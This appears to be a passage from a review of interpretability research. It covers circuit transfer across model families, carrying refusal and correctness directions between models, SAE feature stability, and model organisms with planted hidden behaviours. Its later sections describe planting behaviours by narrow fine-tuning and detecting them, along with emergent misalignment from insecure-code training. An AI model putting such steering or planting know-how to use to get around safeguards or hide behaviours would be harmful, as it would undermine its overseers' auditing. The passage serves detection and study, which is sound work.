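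Venkatesh's controls removed heads in other layers, and Xu's results with random groups of heads show why that isn't enough. On a task of continuing sequences such as the days of the week, removing five random heads from OLMo 1B's first layer lowered accuracy by 58 points on average, compared with 81 points for the five heads Xu had selected. A better control for Qwen2.5 would be to remove the other key-value head in layer 0 and also measure the damage to performance on ordinary text.

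The IOI result starts from a model that was weak at the task before ablation. In Venkatesh's test, Pythia-1.4B's average lead for the right name was only 0.41 logits, about a tenth of what Xu measured for Pythia 1B on other prompts. A lead that small is easy to reduce by 80%. The text of Venkatesh's paper also disagrees with its tables in places. It gives Pythia's range across all tasks as 4 to 135 ablations, although two of the IOI counts are 2 and 3, and it says that Qwen2.5-0.5B needed eight ablations for facts, although the table lists one.

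Finally, as Venkatesh acknowledges, Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and only matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention could isolate its effect. The experiment gives good reason to think that the larger Qwen2.5 models have a first-layer bottleneck that Pythia lacks, but it doesn't show that grouped-query attention causes it.

### Factual recall in GPT, Llama and Qwen

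The Llama models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) offer a partial check, because they also use grouped-query attention. The study covers factual recall in 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models were Llama and Qwen models retrained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 model. Earlier work, mainly on GPT models, had found that feed-forward networks in early layers supply much of the information about a subject, such as "the Eiffel Tower", at the subject's last token.

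Their first test adds noise to the subject's embedding so that the model loses the answer, then restores one component's original activation. The component's indirect effect is

IE = P(answer, noisy subject with the component restored) − P(answer, noisy subject)

If noise cuts the probability of the right answer to 0.1 and restoring one feed-forward network raises it to 0.5, that network's effect is 0.4. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, early feed-forward networks had the largest effects, as expected. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, early attention layers had the largest effects instead.

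In a second test by Choe and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B instead depended on feed-forward networks, just as Llama-3.2-1B did. They restored the subject's representation but kept one module's output corrupted in the layers where the effects had been most concentrated. Blocking attention this way removed only 8% of the effect in Qwen and 11% in Llama, while blocking the feed-forward network removed 84% in Qwen and 89% in Llama.

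Choe and colleagues argue that the second test underestimates attention's role, because information can reach its destination through other heads. They therefore ran a third test, in which they set a module's output at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 predictions still related to the subject. Zeroing early attention lowered this count substantially in Qwen, and much less in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B.

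Their argument is reasonable and fits what Wang and colleagues found about compensating heads. But the third test has a weakness similar to Venkatesh's, since removing attention from several early layers could cause general damage. The intervention is also more severe in some models than others, because five layers are 31% of Llama-3.2-1B, 18% of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 10% of GPT-2 XL. This doesn't explain why Llama was less affected, since it lost the largest share of its layers, but it could explain part of the difference between Qwen and GPT-2 XL.

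There were exceptions within families too. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large, and the third test pointed to attention in Llama-3.2-3B, as it did in Qwen. In the first test, both kinds of module contributed across the Qwen family. A claim that "Llama recalls facts in its early feed-forward networks" would be right for the 1B and 8B models but doubtful for the 3B model.

The DeepSeek models help separate the effects of a model's original training from those of its later training. The one built on Llama-3.1-8B behaved like Llama, and most of those built on Qwen behaved like Qwen, although the 7B version gave inconsistent results. The difference between the two families seems to arise in the original training and mostly survive retraining on another model's output.

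Choe and colleagues looked for the cause of the difference but could not find it. The difference remained when every subject was a single token, and it did not vary with the size of the feed-forward networks, the number of heads or the size of the vocabulary. The type of attention does not explain it either, because Llama and Qwen both use grouped-query attention and still differed. Models with the same type of attention can therefore recall facts differently, and knowing the type is not enough to predict which kind of module supplies the facts. This doesn't directly refute Venkatesh, who measured how many heads a task needs, not which kind of module is involved.

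### Matching circuits that any task would produce

Suppose IOI circuits from two models overlap in their component types and layers. The overlap would mean little if circuits for arithmetic overlapped just as much. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this within individual models, using six tasks and five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

They measured whether circuits were consistent, meaning that the same components appear for different examples of a task, and specific, meaning that removing a task's circuit damages that task more than other tasks. For every example, they took the top 10% of components, and they defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks as the components, and once with the individual neurons inside those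 blocks.

Circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task. With EAP-IG, a task's circuit covered a median of 89% of the circuit for a single example, but removing it lowered accuracy on the task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Circuits made of neurons showed the opposite pattern, with coverage of 4% and an accuracy gap of 29 points. RelP, another method for finding circuits, gave a similar contrast.

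Much of the overlap came from feed-forward blocks that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward blocks. One of the three shared heads attended mainly to the token that marks the start of the text. Addition was one exception in the component-level circuits. Removing the parts unique to its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks.

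Li and Subramani's results matter for comparing circuits between models, although they did not make such comparisons themselves. Two models could appear to share an IOI circuit because both have the same general-purpose components in their early layers. To rule this out, a study needs to show that the IOI circuits of the two models resemble each other more than either resembles the other model's circuit for an unrelated task.

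Researchers who use different methods can also find differences between models that don't exist. EAP-IG and RelP, applied to the same task in the same model, produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). By comparison, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. If one team studies Llama with EAP-IG and another studies Qwen with RelP, they will probably find different circuits even if the models work in the same way.

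### What survives each step outward

Most comparisons between families, including Xu's of three models and Venkatesh's of six, use one training run per model. Since heads in the middle layers can differ considerably between seeds, part of the difference between Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B might also appear between two seeds of Pythia 1B. Neither study measured this. The contrast Choe and colleagues found between Llama and Qwen is somewhat less likely to be due to seeds, because it appeared at more than one size, but they also had no repeated runs.

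With that limitation, the evidence supports different claims at each distance:

| Claim about a circuit | New seed | New size in the family | New family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which numbered head does the job | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Which layer it is in | Often a neighbouring layer | Roughly similar depth at best | Unreliable |
| When it forms in training | Holds closely for previous-token heads | Holds, slightly earlier in larger models | Some support for induction heads |
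| Which kinds of head exist | Holds for previous-token heads | Holds for IOI in Pythia | Similar attention patterns recur |
| What happens when they are removed | Largely untested | Weaker effect in the larger model on ambiguous nouns | Differs, sometimes in direction |
| The general algorithm | Untested for IOI | Similar for IOI in Pythia | Depends on the level of description |

The attention patterns of heads carry over much further than the effects of removing them, so a benchmark that measured only attention would show far more transfer than one that measured the effects of ablation. Attention is also easy to measure in many models, whereas ablation takes more computing power and, as the first-layer results show, needs carefully chosen controls.

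Whether a causal claim holds across models also depends on how specific it is. In all three of Xu's models, heads that read the names near the end of the sentence contribute to the correct name's lead. The more specific claim that removing the heads that attend to the repeated name changes the model's top answer holds in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B but not in OLMoE, where removing them reduces the lead without changing the answer.

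## Whether directions, probes and features carry over between families

Directions and probes carry over between model families more reliably than circuits do, provided that researchers first work out how the two models' activations correspond. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) provides the strongest evidence. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues tested 11 chat models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi), with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model served as both a source, which supplied a tool, and a target, which received one, giving 110 ordered pairs.

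### Carrying a tool through a map

A direction found in Llama has no meaning in Gemma as it stands. The two models' activation vectors usually differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the 500th number in one has no particular relation to the 500th in the other. Armstrong and colleagues therefore learned a translation for each pair of models:

1. Run both models on the same unlabelled prompts. For each prompt, record the residual stream at the last token, at the same relative depth in both models.
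2. Fit a linear map that predicts the target's vector from the source's. They used ridge regression, which looks for the best linear prediction but penalises large weights.
3. Build a tool in the source from labelled examples and pass it through the map.
4. Apply the result to the target, and compare it with a tool built in the target itself and with random directions of the same size.

They transferred three tools this way. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions, and adding it makes a chat model refuse even harmless requests. The correctness direction is the average difference between activations on right and wrong answers to 50 questions. They used it to choose answers on two multiple-choice tests, ARC (school science) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The sentiment probe classifies film reviews as positive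 or negative.

For refusal and correctness, the score is the share of the target's own effect that the carried tool reproduces:

recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_own − E₀)

For refusal, E is the percentage of harmless prompts that the target declines, and E₀ is that percentage with no direction added. Suppose the target normally declines 4% of harmless prompts, its own direction raises this to 84%, and a carried direction raises it to 44%. Recovery is then (44 − 4) / (84 − 4), or 50%. Recovery is above 100% when the carried direction raises the refusal rate more than the target's own direction does.

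For correctness, E is accuracy, and E₀ is the model's accuracy when it chooses the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Recovery is negative if using the carried direction to choose answers gives an accuracy below E₀.

### How much carried over

The result depended heavily on which prompts the researchers used to fit the map. The table gives averages over five repetitions, each with a different sample of prompts, with 95% intervals in parentheses. For sentiment, it gives the accuracy gap in percentage points between the carried probe and the target's own probe, which averaged 89.5% accuracy.

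| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal recovery | Correctness recovery, ARC | Correctness recovery, TruthfulQA | Sentiment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% (37 to 70) | 16% (−23 to 46) | 77% (69 to 85) | −7.8 (−13.4 to −2.6) |
| The same, plus prompts like those the tool works on | 102% (99 to 106) | 88% (66 to 101) | 98% (97 to 100) | +0.2 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% (80 to 96) | 73% (41 to 93) | 82% (79 to 86) | −0.9 (−4.7 to 2.4) |
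| Maths problems only | 2% (0 to 3) | −66% (−95 to −34) | 15% (3 to 24) | −32.0 (−36.3 to −28.0) |
| Control: random source direction, ordinary questions | 0% (0 to 1) | −149% (−185 to −116) | −3% (−13 to 5) | −42.0 (−46.1 to −37.1) |

For refusal, the extra prompts in the second row were 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions, but 16 of each were enough to reach 102% (99 to 107). With the extra prompts in the map, a direction carried from Qwen2.5-7B made Llama-3.1-70B respond to a request for three programming jobs with "I can't help with that information." The same direction, carried through the map for ordinary questions, did not change the normal answer.

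The intervals are wide despite the many pairs because the pairs come from the same 11 models. Armstrong and colleagues resampled models instead of pairs, which is the right choice for generalizing to other models but made the intervals two to three times wider.

Once the map included the extra prompts, model family made no difference to refusal recovery, which averaged 102% both within and between families. Size made no difference either, and a direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% in Llama-3.1-70B. With ordinary questions alone, average refusal recovery depended heavily on the target model, ranging from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B, so a researcher who tested only one of these two would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

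### Why a map fitted on maths problems fails

The maths problems came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. None of them is a harmful request, so the source's activations hardly vary along the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. The regression therefore has no examples of how the target represents that difference, and the penalty on large weights pushes its estimate towards zero.

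Armstrong and colleagues turned this into a coverage score. Ridge regression shrinks the map by the factor s / (s + λ) along each of a set of perpendicular directions in the source's activations, where s measures how much the fitting prompts vary along that direction and λ is the penalty strength. The factor is close to 1 when the prompts vary widely. It falls to 0 along directions where they do not vary at all, so the map discards any part of the tool along those directions. The coverage score c is the tool's length after this shrinking, divided by its original length.

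A tool with a component of 3 along one direction and 4 along another has a length of 5. If the prompts vary widely along the first direction and not at all along the second, the shrunken tool has a length of 3, and c is 0.6.

If the two models do correspond linearly, the angle θ between the carried direction and the target's own has an upper limit:

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

The factor κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. For refusal, coverage averaged 0.46 with maths problems, 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with the extra prompts. When κ is 1, the most favourable case, the limit falls from 28 degrees with ordinary questions to 6 degrees with the extra prompts. Recovery closely followed coverage, averaging 99% in refusal runs with coverage of at least 0.95 and 4% in those below 0.8.

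Coverage depends on the activations that the prompts produce, and the topic of the prompts can be a poor guide to these. The map fitted on the ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the correctness effect on ARC, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The correctness direction applies to a question followed by a possible answer, but the map was fitted on questions alone.

The score compares maps well, but when the prompts are the same for every pair of models, it doesn't predict which pairs will do best (the rank correlation for refusal with ordinary questions was −0.05). A high score therefore doesn't show that two models are alike. A low score is a warning that the map is inadequate, so a failed transfer with low coverage is no evidence that the models differ.

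### What a recovery of 102% means

Armstrong and colleagues take the refusal result as evidence that the mechanism of refusal corresponds across models, but a weaker explanation fits the numbers about as well. The target's own refusal direction is the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Carrying over the source's direction means predicting those two averages from the source's activations and subtracting one from the other. Fitting a map on harmful and harmless prompts uses the target's activations on both kinds, so if the map predicts at all well, the carried direction must be close to the target's own. This only requires the source to represent harmful and harmless prompts differently, not to use that difference to refuse.

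Results from one of the 11 models support the weaker explanation. Mistral-7B declined only 9% of harmful prompts, and adding its own direction made it decline at most 20% of harmless ones. The researchers excluded it as a target for refusal but kept it as a source. With 256 prompts of each kind in the map, every source recovered at least 67% in every target in every run, so a direction that barely works in Mistral-7B worked in the ten other models. The distinction between harmful and harmless requests seems to be what carries over, while the target already had the connection from that distinction to refusing.

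The random controls show that an arbitrary direction has no effect, but they are not conclusive because the random source directions went only through the map fitted on ordinary questions, not the one fitted on harmful prompts as well. A stricter control would use an untrained network as the source. The probes on randomized copies of BERT suggest that a map might be able to predict the target's two averages even from such a network. If it could, a recovery near 100% would be weak evidence about the source.

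The 54% from ordinary questions is lower but more informative. That map was fitted without a set of harmful requests, so the correspondence it captures must hold to some extent beyond ordinary text. The same is true of the sentiment probe, which scored within 8 points of the target model's own probe.

The practical benefit is also smaller than it looks. Carrying the refusal direction over saves no work, since a direction built in the target from the same 32 prompts recovered 97%, against 103% for the carried one in the same comparison. The carried correctness and sentiment tools do have an advantage, because they need no labels for the target. Using the same 200 unlabelled ARC questions, a direction built in the target recovered −14%, compared with 88% for the carried direction. However, whether a review is positive or an answer is correct depends only on the text, so anyone who still has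 the labelled examples used on the source can run the target on them and build a tool for it directly. Carrying should help most when those examples are unavailable, or when the label describes the model itself, such as whether it has learned a fact.

### Is interpretability "not model-specific"?

The title is broader than the evidence from these 11 models supports. They are all transformers trained for chat, date from 2024, and come from five popular families. The study includes no OLMo or Pythia models, no other architecture, and no model trained to reason at length before answering. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar found that a direction that controlled cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly to a reasoning model with the same architecture.

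The averages also exclude targets whose own tool failed, because recovery is calculated by dividing by that tool's effect. This removed Mistral-7B from the refusal results and the two smallest models from the ARC results. The exclusions make sense for measuring whether a tool still works after transfer, but they mean that the 102% figure covers only models known to have a working refusal direction.

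Testing whether every model has a refusal direction doesn't require a map between models. Armstrong and colleagues provide data for this too, because they built a refusal direction in each model for comparison. Added halfway through the network, it made 9 of the 11 models decline at least half of the harmless prompts at some strength. In Qwen2.5-72B it had no effect there at any strength, but adding it three quarters of the way through made the model decline all of them. So the finding that chat models have such a direction held in 10 of 11 models, while the finding that it works at the middle layer held in 9. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for directions that switch a model's output between English and Chinese. They worked in four model families, but the best layers differed substantially.

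A fitted map hides these differences. If the concept has a different location or scale in the target, the map corrects for it. The researchers also chose the strength to suit each target and, for Qwen2.5-72B, the layer as well. High recovery therefore supports the claim that two models' activations are related in a simple way, but it does not mean that someone who read a paper about the source would know where to look in the target.

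### When random directions work as well

An earlier attempt to transfer a direction between families shows why the random controls matter. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code. Such training can also make a model misbehave on unrelated requests, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Syed counted how many of 115 prompts led to unrequested code or similar material, then subtracted the direction separating the fine-tuned model's activations from the original's.

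Subtracting a model's own direction lowered the count by between 21 and 51, while subtracting a random direction of the same length had almost no effect in three of the four models. Directions carried over from another family lowered the count by between 13 and 46 in 6 of the 12 pairs, but in all six, a random direction of the same length produced at least half the reduction.

Oddly, random directions failed in Llama when Syed matched their length to Llama's own direction, but worked when matched to one carried over from Qwen. The most likely reason is that the carried vector was longer, and almost any push of that size disrupts the model enough to stop the unwanted code. Syed also seems to have fitted the maps on the original models' activations, without examples from the fine-tuned versions. If so, the coverage account would predict a poor result. Armstrong and colleagues report that Oozeer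 and colleagues (2025) carried steering vectors between models of up to 3 billion parameters. Oozeer's team fitted its maps on data from each task.

A study by Agarwal (2026) provides little evidence for or against transfer. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Agarwal transferred concept directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. The transferred directions had the desired effect 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the targets' own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. The advantage of the transferred directions was not significant, and the targets' own directions beat the baseline by only 2.3 points, so there was hardly any effect to transfer. Agarwal also found that steering transferred less well to models below about 1.7 billion parameters. Results for the two smallest targets in the 11-model study contradict this, with refusal recoveries of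 97% and 102%.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Researchers often use one direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model, but the two uses can transfer differently. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared them in Llama-3.1-8B, which the 11-model study also used, and in two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For steering, they used the difference between average activations. For detection, they used a version that also accounts for how much activations vary among texts of the same kind. In each model, the direction that best detected truthfulness changed it only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between averages did.

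They fitted their maps on neutral Wikipedia sentences and tested truthfulness and sentiment in all six ordered pairs, for 12 cases. They scored each probe by how often it ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, where guessing gives 0.5. If the target's own probe scores 0.97 and the carried probe scores 0.90, the carried probe keeps 0.40 / 0.47, or 85%, of the target probe's performance above chance.

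Probes carried over between families kept 81% to 91% in all 12 cases. Steering directions kept 44% to 93%, and in 11 of the 12 cases they kept less than the probe. The researchers compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so stronger steering didn't inflate these figures.

The contrast between carried probes and steering is less clear than the raw scores imply. The targets' own probes were almost perfect, which compresses the carried probes' scores near the top of the scale. On a scale that corrects for this, carried probes kept 65% to 79% and were ahead of steering in 9 of the 12 cases. By Sadeghi and Becker's preset thresholds, nine cases were inconclusive. Their maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text, so low coverage may account for some of the lost steering. Adding relevant unlabelled texts,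 as in the 11-model study, would show how much.

A probe that transfers may still read information the target model doesn't use. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer a reasoning problem correctly, then tested each probe on other models. Accuracy averaged 66%, barely above the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the probes relied on changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in another with more problems.

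This is weak evidence that models do not use what they share, since a model could encode that its answer is likely to be wrong without having a better one. The same uncertainty applies to the correctness results in the 11-model study, because Armstrong and colleagues used the correctness direction only to score answers, not to change them. Recoveries of 88% and 98% therefore show that the information is present in a corresponding form, but not whether the models act on it.

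Usama and Chang also cast doubt on a common argument for shared representations, which is that models have high centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA measures how similarly two models arrange the same set of inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 11-model study's supporting analysis, it averaged 0.84 at mid depth, against 0.01 when the researchers shuffled how they paired the inputs. But Usama and Chang found an average of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, models can have high CKA without any training, so shuffled inputs are too easy a baseline.

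### SAE features

None of these studies shows that SAE features carry over. Before comparing features between models, researchers need to know how well features match between two SAEs trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

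An algorithm paired each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize average similarity. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner whether features were compared by the direction that detects them or by the direction the SAE uses to rebuild the activations. The cosine similarity also had to be at least 0.7 for both directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

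Some features without a partner were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted quite accurately where it was active. A second SAE may therefore not learn the same feature, even when the feature has a clear interpretation. The share of features with a partner was higher for an older SAE design than for TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of features to be active at a time, and lower for larger SAEs than for smaller ones.

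Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every SAE or in almost none. The unstable features, which rarely reappeared, mattered less to GPT-2's predictions. Removing a sample of stable features did more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio that roughly compensates for unstable features being active less often. The descriptions of unstable features also more often concerned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

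Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time. Two SAEs can represent the same plane with different pairs of axes, so comparing the axes one by one will show a difference even though the plane is the same. The higher average may be partly due to the choice of model and the smaller SAEs, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

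These figures are an upper limit for comparisons between models. If SAEs from Llama and Qwen shared 30% of their features, the models might differ, or two SAEs trained on Llama alone might share no more than that. Distinguishing these explanations requires training at least two SAEs per model.

The main evidence that features are shared between models lacks this reference point and comes mostly from comparing models in the same family. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired features that were active on the same tokens, then checked whether the paired features had similar geometric relations in both models. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the similarity was 0.70 on one measure, against 0.009 for random pairs. On another measure it was 0.195, a much weaker result but still far above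 random pairs.

Before measuring, they discarded features that were active mainly on punctuation or spaces, and kept only pairs that shared a keyword among their most activating tokens. This typically left about 20% of pairs. The result is good evidence that some features have similar relations in related models, but we can infer little from it about the other 80%. Their pairing method also requires both models to tokenize text identically, which rules out most comparisons between models from different developers.

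Linear maps are another way to use an SAE on a second model, with mixed success. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred SAE weights from smaller models to larger ones. The transferred SAEs needed further training to work, but starting from them could reduce training compute by up to 50%. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) instead mapped Llama's activations into the features of a published SAE for Gemma. Steering vectors translated from those features kept much of their effect in Llama, although vectors built in Llama itself worked better in most settings. Because the map or the further training adapts the features to the new model, neither result shows that an SAE trained from scratch on that model would have found the same ones.

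## Benchmark models with planted behaviours or known circuits

Researchers can't easily check an interpretability method on ordinary models, because the right explanation is usually unknown. They can instead train a small network to follow a chosen algorithm, or fine-tune a language model until it shows a chosen behaviour, and then check whether the method recovers it. They call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism.

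Models built for a benchmark also make it harder for research agents to rely on memory, at least until researchers publish the models and others reuse them. For example, in *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted false facts about cake baking from an earlier study, which an agent trained on that study might recognise. One team can also build dozens of models, since fine-tuning one with a billion parameters typically took Szablewski and colleagues about half an hour on a single GPU.

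The drawback is that these models are less realistic. Developers do not train ordinary language models this way, so a method can succeed or fail on a built model for reasons that do not apply to ordinary ones.

### Training a transformer to follow a given circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 small transformers with known circuits. An older tool, Tracr, could already turn a program directly into transformer weights, but most weights and activations in the resulting models are zero, unlike in any trained network. Gupta and colleagues therefore used Tracr's models as templates for training new ones. They assigned each part of a template to a component of the new network, such as an attention head, and left some components unassigned. Training then penalised three kinds of error:

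- The network gives a wrong answer.
- Researchers replace an assigned component's activation with its activation on another input, and the network's answer differs from the template's answer after the same swap.
- They do this to an unassigned component, and the answer changes.

Suppose the program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", with one component marking each "x" and another averaging the marks. If researchers run the network on "a a a a" but swap in the marks from "x x x x", the network should answer 1, as the program would. Without the third penalty, the assigned components behaved correctly under such swaps, but unassigned components also affected the answer.

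The trained networks resemble ordinary ones more than Tracr's do, in their weight distributions and in how their accuracy changes when researchers remove components that a circuit-finding algorithm rejected. But they are tiny, and each performs a single task. The IOI model has 6 layers with 4 heads each and follows a simplified circuit in which each step occupies a whole layer. Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate SAEs because the models have too few features for a meaningful test.

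They nevertheless argue that if a method cannot find the right circuit in these models, it will not give faithful results in state-of-the-art ones. Their own results cast some doubt on this. Edge attribution patching, a gradient method, performed poorly, and they found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to follow the circuits perfectly. EAP-IG, a variant combining gradients from several points, did about as well as the best method. A gradient method could therefore fail here because of how the models were trained and still work on an ordinary transformer.

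The known circuits might also be incomplete. When Gupta and colleagues set unassigned components to zero, some of the answers changed, but replacing the components with their average didn't change them. They note that the changes may mean the circuits are not entirely correct, but also that researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that there is still no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. This helps explain why newer benchmarks, including MIB, still use InterpBench models. But the paper found too few distinct combinations of model and task in InterpBench to test whether a learned circuit-finder generalizes to new ones, so it added more. It also kept related cases together in either the training or the test data, since a circuit-finder could otherwise score well by recognising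 a near-copy of a training case.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Planting a behaviour in an existing language model avoids the problem of size. This is usually done by narrow fine-tuning, which trains the model further on data almost entirely about the behaviour. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that this can make the behaviour far too easy to find.

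They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated texts and, at each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference between their activations across the texts. They then interpreted this difference by translating it into words and by adding it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text. One model organism, based on Qwen2.5-7B, had learned to prefer cats by training on lists of numbers. The words closest to its activation difference included "cat" and "kitty", and when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model's response included "a cozy cat coffee".

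The study covered 33 organisms based on 7 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. An agent that saw these results and could send five prompts to the models identified at least the broad topic of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but not the results. The agent with the results did about equally well when the organisms were compared with the model from before chat training, so the narrow fine-tuning was detectable even among the changes from chat training. Chat training itself left little or no trace of this kind.

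Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing "cake" all the time. They tested this in three fine-tuned models by replacing the activations along the difference direction with the original model's. As overfitting would imply, all three became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

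Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. One unrelated text for every ten about the behaviour was enough to weaken them substantially, and with equal amounts, no agent's average grade was above the level for naming the topic. The drawback was that the models sometimes learned the planted facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Training on fewer texts had a similar benefit and drawback.

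### One behaviour, planted seven ways

If the training recipe can make a behaviour easier to find, a method's score on an organism partly reflects the recipe. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the recipe matters by planting the same behaviours with seven techniques. Three are fine-tuning on example conversations, fine-tuning on documents that mention the behaviour indirectly, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data to each gives three more. For the seventh, integrated DPO, they reran OLMo's original DPO training instead of fine-tuning separately, after changing or adding response pairs amounting to less than 2.5% of the roughly 378,000 in that stage.

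The behaviours were the false cake facts, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the topic is military. There are 42 organisms across two base models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in a different order, and 5 repeat submarine models with newly generated data, which brings the total to 61.

They adjusted the amount of training and the learning rate so that all versions of a behaviour appeared about equally often in response to relevant prompts. Then they tried to detect the behaviour using four methods, each applied to the difference between the organism's activations and those of an earlier version of the model:

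- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words.
- Activation steering adds the difference to the activations while the organism writes, and a language model guesses the behaviour from the results.
- The logit lens converts the difference into token probabilities.
- The Jacobian lens does the same, with a correction for how representations change between layers.

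The submarine behaviour in OLMo shows how much the technique matters. The logit-lens score is the sum of the probabilities of the relevant tokens among the top 100, averaged over positions in the text. OLMo's last layer is layer 15.

| Training technique | Responses that mention submarines | Logit-lens score, layer 14 | Logit-lens score, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
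| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| DPO, unmixed | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Conversations, unmixed | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

The original OLMo mentioned submarines in 20.7% of its responses. All five organisms show the behaviour about equally often, but their scores at layer 15 differ by a factor of 20, and the organism that shows it most often scores lowest. The organism that scores highest at layer 15 scores lowest at layer 14. The table leaves out the two document-trained organisms because a language model could partly guess their behaviour from ordinary responses, without any interpretability method.

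No technique was consistently the easiest to detect. Integrated DPO came closest to a consistent result. Its scores for the activation oracle and steering were the lowest or second-lowest in essentially every case, but the logit lens gave a different result for Italian food. Generating new training data for the submarine behaviour made it harder to detect with the logit lens and steering, even though the behaviour was about as strong. Changing the base model sometimes kept the order of the techniques, as with Italian food, and sometimes changed it considerably, as with cakes. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests the other differences aren't due to chance. But the researchers tested this only on the cake models, whose scores were mostly too low to vary much.

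Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* and found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. Szablewski and colleagues point out that AuditBench did not explicitly match the strength of the behaviour between versions, so the difference could be partly because stronger behaviours are easier to notice.

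The same issue may explain a disagreement about mixing in unrelated data. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle on OLMo, mixing clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues found a reliable reduction, but they added unrelated data to a fixed amount of behaviour-related data, which weakened some of the planted beliefs. Szablewski and colleagues instead trained until the behaviours were equally strong. Weaker behaviours may therefore explain some of the benefit reported in 2025, although the two studies also used different detection methods.

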